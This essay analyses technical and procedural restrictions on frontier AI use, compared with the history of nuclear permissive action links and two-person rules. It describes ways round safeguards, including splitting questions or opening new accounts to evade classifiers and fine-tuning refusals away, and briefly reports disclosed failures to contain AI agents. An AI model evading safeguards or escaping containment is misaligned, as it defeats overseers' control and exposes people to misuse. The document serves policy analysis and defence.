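# Technical locks on the use of frontier AI models, and whether rules alone are enough

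## What it means to restrict the use of an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models, and the governments that regulate or buy them, try to limit who uses them and for what. For example, they try to prevent a model from helping with chemical weapons, being used from certain countries, or attacking computers outside a test. Some limits are words in a contract, a policy, an order or an instruction to the model. Others are mechanisms, such as a lock on the file that holds the model or a filter that blocks an answer. People responsible for nuclear weapons have long had to consider how far words are enough and what mechanisms add where words fall short. The question is fairly new for AI, where much of the answer depends on who physically has the model.

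### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training sets the weights. In the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training, done afterwards on a chosen and usually much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to fit a model to a subject or to teach it conduct, such as declining to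 explain how to build a bomb.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, as happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. It needs only the model's weights, some fairly standard software and enough computing power. The weights hold the results of the developer's data, staff work and months of training. RAND, the American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because a thief who copies them can exploit the whole investment without having made it.

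Locking a model's weights does not fully prevent its capabilities from spreading. A developer who is allowed to ask the model a great many questions can train a weaker "student" model on its answers, and the student picks up part of the "teacher" model's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways capabilities spread even from models whose weights stay secret.

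Most people use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Some developers keep a model's weights private and let customers send requests over a network, through a website or an application programming interface (API). The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point explains that these developers can update, restrict or withdraw the model, and can see who is using it and for what. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and whoever downloads it can change it.

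### From the user to the chip and back

Suppose a chemist asks a model that runs on its provider's servers how a certain toxin binds to nerve cells. A password or digital key first links the request to a customer's account. The provider can ask that customer for identity documents, refuse customers from certain countries, limit some models to certain customers, or cap the number of requests. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the May 2026 documentation of Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found controls of this kind in production at all four. The caps vary widely. Anthropic, for example, allowed 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 4,000 on its fourth.

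The next step is the input check. A classifier, a separate model that blocks forbidden kinds of requests or answers, screens the question before it reaches the main model. If the question passes, the main model may still refuse it, because fine-tuning has taught it to refuse certain requests. These trained refusals are stored in the weights, so copying the weights copies them too.

Chips must have the model's weights in memory to compute an answer. The provider can keep the weights encrypted everywhere else and decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or change. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip proving what hardware it is and what software it is running. Whoever holds the decryption key can require that statement first and send the key only to a machine running approved software.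 Ansari found the necessary hardware on the market, but none of the four providers offered attested inference through its model interface. The chip itself could also limit where it works or what it runs.

The answer then goes through an output check on its way back to the chemist. Some classifiers scan the answer while the model is still producing it and can cut it off midway.

When a model acts as an agent, running code, opening web pages and operating other software on the user's behalf, developers can also put barriers in the network around it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the industry body's member AI developers, lists isolated environments ("sandboxes") with limited network access, restricted file permissions, time limits, and human approval before code runs. These measures can still limit the damage when every other safeguard has failed.

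If the chemist runs the weights on her own computer, she needs no account, and she can leave out the input and output checks because they are optional software. The refusals remain until she fine-tunes them away, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough for that. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assigns ownership of the safeguards inside a model to the provider when access is through an API, and to whoever runs the model when the weights are open. Only restrictions built into the file's encryption or the chip can still bind her. Ansari, too, is left with only hardware controls for a model on a private machine with no network supervisor.

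Open-weight models also limit how long a restriction on a served model can keep a capability from people, even if the restriction itself works well. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a provider that denies someone a capability today is mostly delaying their access until a model with a comparable capability can be downloaded. That delay can still be useful, especially if defenders use the time.

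### Rules, barriers and mixtures of the two

A procedural rule is a restriction that works only if people or systems obey it. A technical barrier stops a use, or makes it harder, whether or not the user obeys. The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly the same distinction between technical measures, which change the model or its infrastructure, and administrative measures, which set policies and procedures for making decisions.

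Most safeguards combine a technical barrier with a rule. A password is a barrier, but the decision about who receives it is a rule, and an impostor who persuades a clerk to issue one doesn't have to attack the barrier. Verified access, which gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked, works the same way on a larger scale. The Forum's example is a version of a model that discusses pathogens more freely and is open only to verified medical researchers. Software controls which accounts can reach that version, but someone still has to decide whether an applicant is a medical researcher and whether her work is what she claims.

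Classifiers also depend on written rules. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so the filter's boundaries can be no better than the list's. Suspending a customer's access is a technical measure too, but Anthropic's staff apply it under a written policy, with responses ranging from slowing an account down to closing it.

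Trained refusals are harder to classify, because the same safeguard can be a barrier against one party and a rule for another. For the user they are a barrier, because they block him whether or not he consents. For the model they look more like a rule it has learned to follow, and the Forum concedes that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact. By comparison, an agent told to stay off the internet is under a rule, while an agent whose network cable is unplugged faces a barrier.

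The words "or makes it costly" matter in the definition because few barriers around AI are absolute. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* described tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success. Then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.5, so *p* is about 7%. The attacker would succeed 97% of the time with fifty attempts and 19% of the time with three. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some requests may have no way through, so these figures are not estimates. But they show why a filter's effectiveness depends so heavily on the account system around it. A provider that closes an account after three suspicious requests makes the same filter much stronger, at least until the attacker opens more accounts or splits the question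 into harmless-looking pieces. The Frontier Model Forum reports both as known ways around a classifier.

Rules still have value. *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that a company's "red lines" matter only when backed by enforceable technical and contractual safeguards, and otherwise work mainly as signalling. The piece is a two-minute commentary and does not test this claim. It notably includes contracts among the safeguards, although a contract does not stop anyone at the moment of use. A contract can make a breach expensive afterwards, provided that somebody notices and a court or regulator is willing and able to act.

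### Whom the restriction is aimed at

The obvious targets of a restriction are outsiders with no legitimate access, such as thieves, spies and customers whom the provider has banned. Encryption, passwords and guarded buildings are meant to keep them out.

Locks on the model file do not stop an authorised user who exceeds the agreed purpose, because that user has already passed them. The only technical measure that might is a check on the user's requests and the model's responses. If that check is missing or fails, the remaining safeguards are the contract and the log of the user's requests.

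Insiders work for the organisation that holds the model and have access through their jobs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to address the risk they pose by dividing the company internally, with strong access controls limiting who can reach the training environments, code and weights. The people who administer those controls are also insiders.

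An owner or government that runs the model, or can give orders to those who do, may control the account system, the classifiers and the logs. It can often lift a barrier simply by deciding to.

Lastly, a restriction may apply to the model itself when it works as an agent. The Institute for Law & AI co-hosted a meeting on this in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had all, within a few weeks, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026).

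Ansari's ratings show how much the adequacy of a restriction depends on whom it targets. He lists twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits at the time of use, and finds that fifteen already have a commercial basis in production. He rates thirteen of the twenty as adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one, such as an intelligence service. None is adequate against a state that operates the model itself, because nearly all of them depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the platform. In that case, he rates seventeen as inadequate and three as giving partial cover.

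These ratings are one author's judgements, not experimental measurements. A second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms, but for readiness rather than strength against opponents. The exact counts could easily shift, but the overall pattern seems hard to dispute, since a filter cannot restrain someone who can switch it off.

### Six questions for every case

Whether a safeguard works depends on whom it is meant to restrict. One that looks excellent against a thief may do nothing to restrict a paying customer, and people who argue about whether "the lock works" often have different targets in mind.

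The key holder is the person or body able to lift a technical barrier. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the code, so one party can hold the weapon and another the code. A provider that serves an AI model usually holds both the model and the key. If the provider is the party that needs restraining, the barrier restrains it only as a rule would, because the provider can lift it.

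A barrier can enforce only the distinctions it can detect. A classifier reads text, and the same question about a pathogen may come from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack. Language can also be a problem. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, classifiers trained on English miss Hindi, and miss Hindi mixed with English in Latin script altogether. Sometimes the law draws a distinction that the company cannot apply in practice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that a government order of June 2026 barred foreign persons from two Anthropic models, and that the company concluded it had to shut off both models for everyone.

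The designers of a technical lock must decide in advance whether it will block or permit use when it fails. If a classifier crashes, the service must either withhold the answer or send it unchecked. If a chip needs regular permission from a remote server, a dropped connection will stop legitimate work, but letting the chip run without permission means that users can bypass the lock by cutting the connection. Even when a lock is working, a stricter setting catches more abuse but also refuses more legitimate requests.

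Customers and regulators mostly have to take the provider's word for which model is running and which filters are on. Ansari found that none of the providers he surveyed cryptographically signs its evaluation results, so anyone relying on those results has to trust the provider to report them honestly. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer exist for small models, but they are still far too slow and expensive for frontier models. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what is running, gives more assurance than the provider's word but less than a proof, and it depends on the chip being trustworthy.

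Restrictions also burden legitimate users, who may wait longer for answers because every check takes time and computing power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates that using a second language model to do the checking doubles the cost. Legitimate users also have some ordinary medical questions refused, and they give up some privacy because a provider that looks for misuse has to keep records. In May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, with exceptions for customers who obtained its approval.

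## Coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, many of them for aircraft and missiles that allied crews operated. American law forbade any foreign government to possess one, so the weapons had to stay under American control while being close enough for allied crews to use within minutes. For several years, only guards, keys and agreements maintained that control. President Kennedy ordered coded locks in June 1962, after a congressional committee visited Europe to see how well those arrangements worked.

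### Custody by guard and key

In December 1957, NATO governments decided to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. The allies would build the storage sites and protect them from outside attack, and American detachments would hold the warheads until ordered to release them. The arrangement rested on the term "custody". The Atomic Energy Act refers to possession, control, use and transfer, but *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) (1978), points out that the Act never uses the word "custody". NATO's military headquarters took it to mean enough American control that anyone without authority would need "an act of force" to get at a weapon, but did not specify how much force.

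The definition worked reasonably well for slower weapons. Crews of the Honest John rocket or the eight-inch howitzer could expect hours of warning, so the Americans kept the warheads in storage. Even after fitting a warhead to its rocket, they could hold back the arming plug, without which the weapon could not detonate. Some Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missiles had to stand ready on their launchers. For these, the custodians kept the arming plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

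Weapons on fifteen-minute alert made American custody difficult to maintain. By early 1960 NATO's supreme commander had authorised two aircraft per squadron to stand at that readiness in each allied air force he considered capable of it. Thor and Jupiter missiles stood on the launch pad with their warheads fitted, because removing a vital part and putting it back would have taken too long. Launching one required two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an allied officer. American custody, in the Office's phrase, "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

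In 1958 Defense Department witnesses assured Congress that the nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft or missile meant to carry them. Ramey recalled that assurance in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, but concluded that the two-key system gave the United States joint custody at most. He was staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the group of senators and representatives that oversaw the nuclear programme, and he complained that the committee was officially told about the two keys only after it asked.

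The committee's members disagreed about when American possession ended. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft made possession joint, and that this required a new law. Representative Chet Holifield thought American custody lasted until the aircraft took off. The State and Defense Departments held that the President could legally let the aircraft take off when an attack was imminent.

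### The inspection of 1960

Holifield led a subcommittee on a tour of NATO's nuclear bases in November and December 1960. Its report, which reached the White House early in 1961, described complete nuclear weapons aboard allied aircraft and missiles. NATO's supreme commander had decided on this arrangement in January 1960 and put it into effect in July, but the Defense Department had not told the committee. The subcommittee saw "serious doubt" that such limited American possession satisfied the law. It recommended, among other things, a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

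Holifield put the complaint more bluntly when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a closed session that September. He said that for all practical purposes the United States had turned custody over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He called American possession a fiction because the legal term no longer matched who could physically reach and use the weapons. He also worried about espionage and unstable host governments. During the tour, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, had suggested an electronic device whose master control would stay with Americans, in case someone seized the weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt" broke out.

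A State Department observer who toured the bases in April 1962 described them in much more detail in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a Jupiter site, three missiles stood upright inside a double fence. Allied personnel controlled the gate and guarded the missiles. Normally one American air policeman walked inside the fence. He carried a pistol for his own protection and had orders to watch the warheads but not to guard them. An American officer in the launching van wore the keys. The Americans could not reach their warheads unless the allied crew lowered the missile, and removing all the warheads in an emergency would have taken 45 hours. The observer called American custody of the Jupiters "essentially symbolic". More generally, he thought allied forces could easily take weapons already fitted to aircraft or missiles, and that the Americans had no effective plan to stop them.

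Holifield was more favourable after what seems to have been the same tour, telling Lemnitzer that security had improved greatly. The two judgements are compatible, because Holifield was praising the selection and training of the American custodians, including checks on their emotional stability, while the observer was asking what those custodians could physically prevent.

### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to always work when it orders their use and never work otherwise. These two aims conflict because most measures against misuse add something that can fail when the order is genuine, a problem called the always/never trade-off. A code lock can stop a thief from using a weapon, but it also stops a loyal crew if the headquarters that would send the code has been destroyed.

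Lemnitzer emphasized the second danger, that locks would make the weapons less ready for use. He accepted that they could be useful in some places, but he feared that a hurried device could in effect disarm American forces. He expected communications to be unreliable in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops left with weapons they could not use because a headquarters had been hit or a line had failed. He particularly doubted the need for locks on weapons held only by Americans, because foreigners had no chance to seize them.

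Holifield was glad to hear it. The committee had pressed for locks to guard against seizure and sabotage, but he thought the administration had gone too far by including weapons on American ships. He had also seen weak communications, including at one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. The committee also worried that the government would fit locks to every weapon before it had any experience operating the locks.

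Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had already given the administration's answer in May. The hardware was simple, and he believed it was generally agreed that it would not make the weapon itself less reliable. The weapon would still be useless if the combination did not arrive, but he treated this as a problem of communication and management, whose difficulty depended on who held the combination. Any level of command could hold it. If circumstances required, headquarters could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon, restoring readiness to its level before the lock.

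This answer is good, but it does not remove the trade-off. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters protects against a reckless custodian, but unlocking the weapon then depends on the telephone line. Giving the custodian the code removes that dependence, but the lock then protects only against people who cannot get the code from him. Wiesner offered a way to move between these arrangements as a crisis developed, but somebody would have to notice that the line was about to fail and send the codes while it still worked.

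### National Security Action Memorandum 160

In May 1961, Kennedy suspended shipments of additional weapons for allied forces while his staff reviewed NATO strategy. National Security Action Memorandum 143, dated 10 April 1962, let the shipments resume and directed the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, to produce permissive links as soon as practicable. On 1 May, officials told Holifield and his senior colleagues about the resumption, according to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962).

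On 6 June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, and for all those it would send there later, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". He did so in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), and attached a memo of 29 May in which Wiesner set out five programmes, each covering more weapons than the one before.

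| Alternative | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal 1963 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert (four per squadron) | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, British ones included | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
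| IV | Alternative III, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
| V | Alternative IV, plus American systems in Britain and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Kennedy chose Alternative V. Locks on every weapon for allied forces would have cost $10.2 million, so the remaining $13.2 million, more than half of the total, paid for locks on weapons that American forces would fire.

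The order does not explain why American forces were to have locks too. Holifield told Lemnitzer that officials at the White House, Defense and State had argued for treating the alliance uniformly. They had recently decided to keep two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons off allied alert aircraft, and had then taken them off American alert aircraft as well. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, writes that senior officers thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted the American military. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the locks for decades, thinks they were mistaken and that the original concern was host countries and bases that Warsaw Pact troops might overrun. The record mostly supports him, but the officers' suspicion had some basis, because Wiesner did name "our own" forces among those who might use a weapon without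 authority.

Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder to achieve than the last: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat, and making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force. He thought existing safeguards had already dealt at least partly with the lone individual, and that the proposed equipment would give "further (and probably decisive)" protection. The equipment would also deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. It could not fully protect a seized weapon, because the captors would have time to work around the lock. Full protection would require the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

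Wiesner's review did not cover the legal requirements, and the State Department's observer had given a reason to doubt that a lock would meet them. He thought that replacing the American officer's launch key at the Jupiter sites with a combination lock would add one more obstacle, but that once the officer was out of the way, a determined user could still get at the electrical circuit and launch the missile. In September, three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield was still asking for a change in the law to replace what he called an "illegal fiction". The locks gave Americans more real control, but they did not settle whether a bomb mounted on an allied aircraft was in American possession.

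The locks made it easier to deploy such bombs. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the generals came to accept the locks because the locks let them place tactical weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. A good lock can make its owner willing to distribute the locked item more widely, so the lock's effect on the total danger is harder to work out than its effect on any one weapon.

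### From combination locks to coded switches

An official named Taylor visited the two laboratories working on the problem and described their work in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962). Sandia Corporation had a simple combination lock for the Jupiters that its engineers could also fit to other existing weapons, though not all. An intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart would need two to four hours to defeat it. The Livermore laboratory wanted a lock that would resist both misuse and tampering by an ally seizing a weapon, a thief, or a saboteur trying to fire or ruin the weapon. This lock would take several years to develop and require a special communications network to deliver the code in time. Engineers could build it only into new weapons.

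The programme that Wiesner described to Kennedy relied on hardware that was already available. Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which keeps a weapon inoperable until it receives a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and the eight-inch shell, would be kept in safes that destroyed their contents if someone broke in. The Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile that troops might carry close to the front, would get no device because none suitable existed. Wiesner also wanted an electronic lock built into the electronics of every future weapon, and research on self-destruction if someone tried to bypass the lock.

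Public information about later generations of locks is fragmentary. Bellovin, who never held a security clearance, gathered it from technical publications, library research and Freedom of Information Act requests. He reports that the newest locks contain a microprocessor and that recent codes have six or twelve digits. There are separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, disarming them, testing the lock and changing its key. The weapon disables itself permanently after too many wrong entries. Early locks could be bypassed, though with difficulty, and some carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. The most recent type he describes, Category F, appears to have no bypass.

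The limit on wrong entries matters at least as much as the length of the code. A six-digit code has one million possible values. If the weapon allows ten attempts (the real number is not public), someone who enters ten different codes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the right one. With twelve digits, the chance falls to 1 in 100 billion. Without any limit, a thief entering one six-digit code every five seconds could try all one million in about 58 days.

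This assumes that the code is random and secret and that the thief has only one weapon. The code used for years on American land-based strategic missiles, eight zeros, was neither random nor secret. If the thief captures a hundred weapons that share a code, he can spread a thousand different guesses across them. That raises his chance to 1 in 1,000, and a correct guess opens every weapon he has not already disabled. If each weapon has its own code, his chance of opening at least one is still about 1 in 1,000, but a correct guess opens only that weapon. Wiesner mentioned separate numbers for separate weapons as an option, though this would make communications more complicated.

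An AI content filter is easier to get past by trial and error than a coded lock, because a user can word a forbidden question in countless ways but only one code opens the lock.

### Why the lock sits deep inside

At the Jupiter sites, the American officer's key worked a switch in a van, but anyone with tools and time could reach the circuit behind the switch. A better lock on the switch would not have protected that circuit. The optional filters around a downloaded AI model have the same weakness, because they are separate from the model and a user can run it without them.

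A nuclear weapon has better places for a lock because it explodes properly only under very specific conditions. Detonators have to set off the explosive shell around the nuclear material at precisely the right moments, and they need a high voltage to do so. Designers already isolate the detonators from stray electricity to prevent accidents. One safety device passes power only after receiving a particular 24-bit signal, and jams at the first wrong bit. The signal is unclassified because it only has to be a pattern that a fire, crash or short circuit is unlikely to produce. A permissive action link has to stop a person who is trying to get in, so its code must be secret.

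Bellovin can only infer how the two fit together. He notes hints in several sources that the lock interrupts the high-voltage path, and suggests that the first models used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines. He thinks the microprocessor in newer models may supply a key that decrypts the signal from the weapon's environmental sensors, which check that the weapon has flown the expected path. Without the code, the signal would remain unreadable and the switches would not pass current. He also considers a design that encrypts the timing of the explosion, but finds no published evidence for it. Modern weapons fire their explosive from only two points, so there is little timing to encrypt. He says he still knows nothing definite about how the locks work. A former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency has also claimed that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent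 public-key cryptography in the 1960s, but Bellovin found nothing conclusive to support the claim.

Bellovin concludes that the lock should sit inside a tamper-resistant skin and block a path that every route to detonation must use. The weapon should not contain the code that opens the lock, so a captor who takes the weapon apart learns how the lock works but not the code. He quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing such a lock to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. These general principles are more certain than Bellovin's circuit diagrams.

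### What the locks left unrestricted

A permissive action link checks a numeric code but cannot detect whether the person entering it has a lawful order, has misunderstood one or is acting on his own, so it does not restrict anyone who has the code. This was deliberate in Europe, where the United States wanted to restrain allies, thieves and its own units in the field while keeping its leaders free to act. The law reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President, but Bellovin notes that presidents have delegated some of that authority so that an attack on Washington could not prevent a response. Delegates who also have the code can unlock the weapons.

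A coded lock also protects only against a nuclear explosion. In 1958 an American airman threatened to kill himself by firing his pistol into an atomic bomb. The Defense Department confirmed the episode, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Control of A-Bombs*, and said the shots could not have caused a nuclear explosion but might have set off the TNT, which no code would have prevented. The department gave the incident as one reason for a new order requiring everyone who handled nuclear weapons to be tested for emotional disturbance.

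Wiesner expected Alternative V to be complete by August 1964, but installation took far longer. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and that half of all permissive action links in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap in 1962.

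## Nuclear weapons kept under rules alone

Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered nuclear weapons in NATO commands but not the Minuteman missiles that the Air Force began putting into silos in the United States later that year. By one well-documented account, Minuteman crews could fire without a code from anyone else until 1977. American missile submarine crews could do something similar until the 1990s, and British submarine crews apparently still can.

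### The eight zeros

The United States Department of Defense considered a lock for its Minuteman missiles. Its August 1963 memorandum, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, put off the decision until officials had considered a feasibility report. By 1973 the underground launch control centres had a panel with eight small wheels for entering a code.

To launch a Minuteman, the crew first enables the missile, so that it can accept a launch command, and then turns keys to send the command. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who later became a Princeton researcher, claims that before 1977 crews could enable the missile only with all eight wheels set to zero, and that every crew knew this.

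His evidence comes from the Air Force's technical manuals. In the 1973 edition, the wheels are set to zero "under normal conditions", so crews could still have dialled something else in a war. The launch checklist is better evidence, because it included a step for turning the enabling switch but none for entering a code. A code-entry step first appeared in the March 1978 edition, after the Air Force had replaced the panels.

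The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no crew had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. According to the reply, as quoted by the history blog Commonplace Facts (2020), enabling and launching were separate processes, and launch commands came from two control centres and used codes that the centres did not store. Blair answers that this was the system after 1977. He complains that the Air Force showed Congress a picture of the new panel without mentioning that it had replaced an older one.

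Blair has the better case. Strategic Air Command ran the missiles, and he quotes its official history for 1977, which says the command needed to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. This implies that the centres had the code. The denial might still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to a second panel, so the number that reached the missile may have been something other than eight zeros. This is a guess, and it would not change much, since the crew already had everything it needed to enable the missile.

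Blair thinks Strategic Air Command kept the zeros because it worried more about a slow launch than an unauthorised one, according to IFLScience, a popular science site. The change in 1977 came from the command's plan to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would be on duty more often. To make this bearable, the command decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. That broke the rule that two people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, so the command needed a technical substitute. Blair says crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

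Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused two kinds of lock. A permissive action link is part of the weapon, whereas the Minuteman panel was part of a "use control system", which governs the missile. A thief who removed the warhead would leave the panel behind and have to defeat only the warhead's other safety mechanisms. The zeros did not surprise Bellovin, because he held that permissive action links were a defence against capture and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. His distinction between the two locks is correct and useful, but Wiesner's memo to Kennedy shows that his claim about the purpose of permissive action links is too strong. Neither point affects Blair's main claim that the crews did not depend on an outside code.

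### How the two-person rule works

Until 1977, other officers were the main obstacle to an unauthorised launch by a Minuteman officer. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, point out that "two-person rule" can refer to different arrangements. Two people may have to perform a physical action together, or a second official may have to be present to verify the order. A country can also give launchers and warheads separate chains of command. China, for example, still stored its warheads apart from its missiles in 2019, and one analyst believes that each had its own chain of command.

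Launching a Minuteman missile requires officers to act together. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the present system, explains that both officers in a control centre must turn a key and three switches at the same moment. This sends one "vote" to the missile. A launch normally takes votes from two centres, so an unauthorised launch would normally need at least four officers in two places. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of American launch authority, counts five crews of two for each squadron of 50 missiles. However, Lewis and Tertrais cite Blair as describing circumstances in which one crew can launch all 50.

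The voting also protects against officers who refuse a genuine order, so the designers used the same mechanism for both sides of the always/never trade-off. If three entire crews (six officers) refused, the missiles would still fly, because the remaining two crews would supply the votes. Four officers could prevent the launch, but only if they belonged to four different crews. Other crews can also override a centre that tries to block an authorised launch.

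The protection this gives depends on whether the officers would go wrong independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer in a thousand would join an unauthorised launch, regardless of what the others would do. The chance that both members of a given crew are willing is one in a million. Five crews make ten possible pairs, so the chance that at least two whole crews are willing is about 10 × (1/1,000)⁴, or 1 in 100 billion. Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that something, such as a persuasive commander or a forged order, sways all of them together. The total risk becomes about 100,000 times larger, and adding more officers who are open to the same influence does not reduce it.

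Sealed authenticators guard against forged orders. Each crew keeps a sealed card in a locked safe, and when an order arrives, the officers open the safe and compare the codes on the card with those in the message. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish these authenticating codes, which prove that an order is legitimate, from enabling codes, which unlock missiles and warheads. If the authenticating codes do not match, an honest crew will not fire, but the card cannot physically stop a dishonest crew. When the enabling code is held outside the crew, neither crew can fire without receiving it.

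Screening is meant to keep dishonest or unstable people out of the crews. Under the Air Force's Personnel Reliability Program, monitors check that people with access to nuclear weapons are mentally, physically and personally fit. Wiese notes that they look for people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered.

The screening has sometimes failed. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* recounts a 2014 Air Force investigation that found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine or ecstasy. Investigators also discovered 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92. Misconduct on this scale is hard to explain as dozens of unconnected lapses, and the reassuring arithmetic depends on lapses being unconnected, though cheating on an exam is much less serious than launching a missile.

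### Submarines and the British exception

In 2007 the British government disclosed that its nuclear weapons had no permissive action links. According to UK Defence Journal, a trade publication, Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs were armed by turning a simple key in a lock like those on bicycles, until the last of them were withdrawn in 1998. Earlier, when Lord Kennet asked in Parliament whether Britain's new Trident submarine missiles would have coded devices, the government had replied that it did not discuss command arrangements in detail (Hansard, 1995).

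Britain now keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and only the prime minister may authorise their use. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the procedure in *United Kingdom*. Two operators handle the prime minister's message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the captain and the executive officer then open a safe containing further codes and the firing trigger.

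All these steps help the crew confirm that the order is genuine, but the crew does not need a number that only London holds. Gower, using only public information, deduces that each submarine sails with everything it needs to launch.

He attributes the missing lock to Britain's "last resort" policy. Each new prime minister writes a letter to every submarine captain, to be opened only if a devastating attack seems to have destroyed the government. An enemy therefore cannot prevent retaliation by destroying London. A code kept in London would defeat this plan, and a code kept in the submarine's safe would do little to restrain its officers. An outside code is easier to justify in the United States, whose command aircraft can send launch orders if the centres on the ground are destroyed.

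The Ministry of Defence gave another reason in a 2007 statement, quoted by Lewis and Tertrais. It argued that safeguards like permissive action links were "not relevant" because so many people have to act together to fire from a submarine. This argument has some force, since a captain acting without orders would need many people to ignore irregularities they could see. But they would be one crew under one captain, far from any other source of information, so their judgements would hardly be independent. Without an outside lock, Britain has to trust its officers to follow orders and to refuse a captain who acts without them.

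In the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Submarines* (2020), a minister told Parliament that the captain must confirm that an order to fire meets the authentication requirements. This rule governs the authority to launch, which Lewis and Tertrais stress is different from the ability to launch. Only the prime minister has that authority, but the crew is able to launch. Britain's missiles have not been targeted since 1994 and are normally at several days' notice to fire, which would probably slow an unauthorised launch. However, the submarine carries target information.

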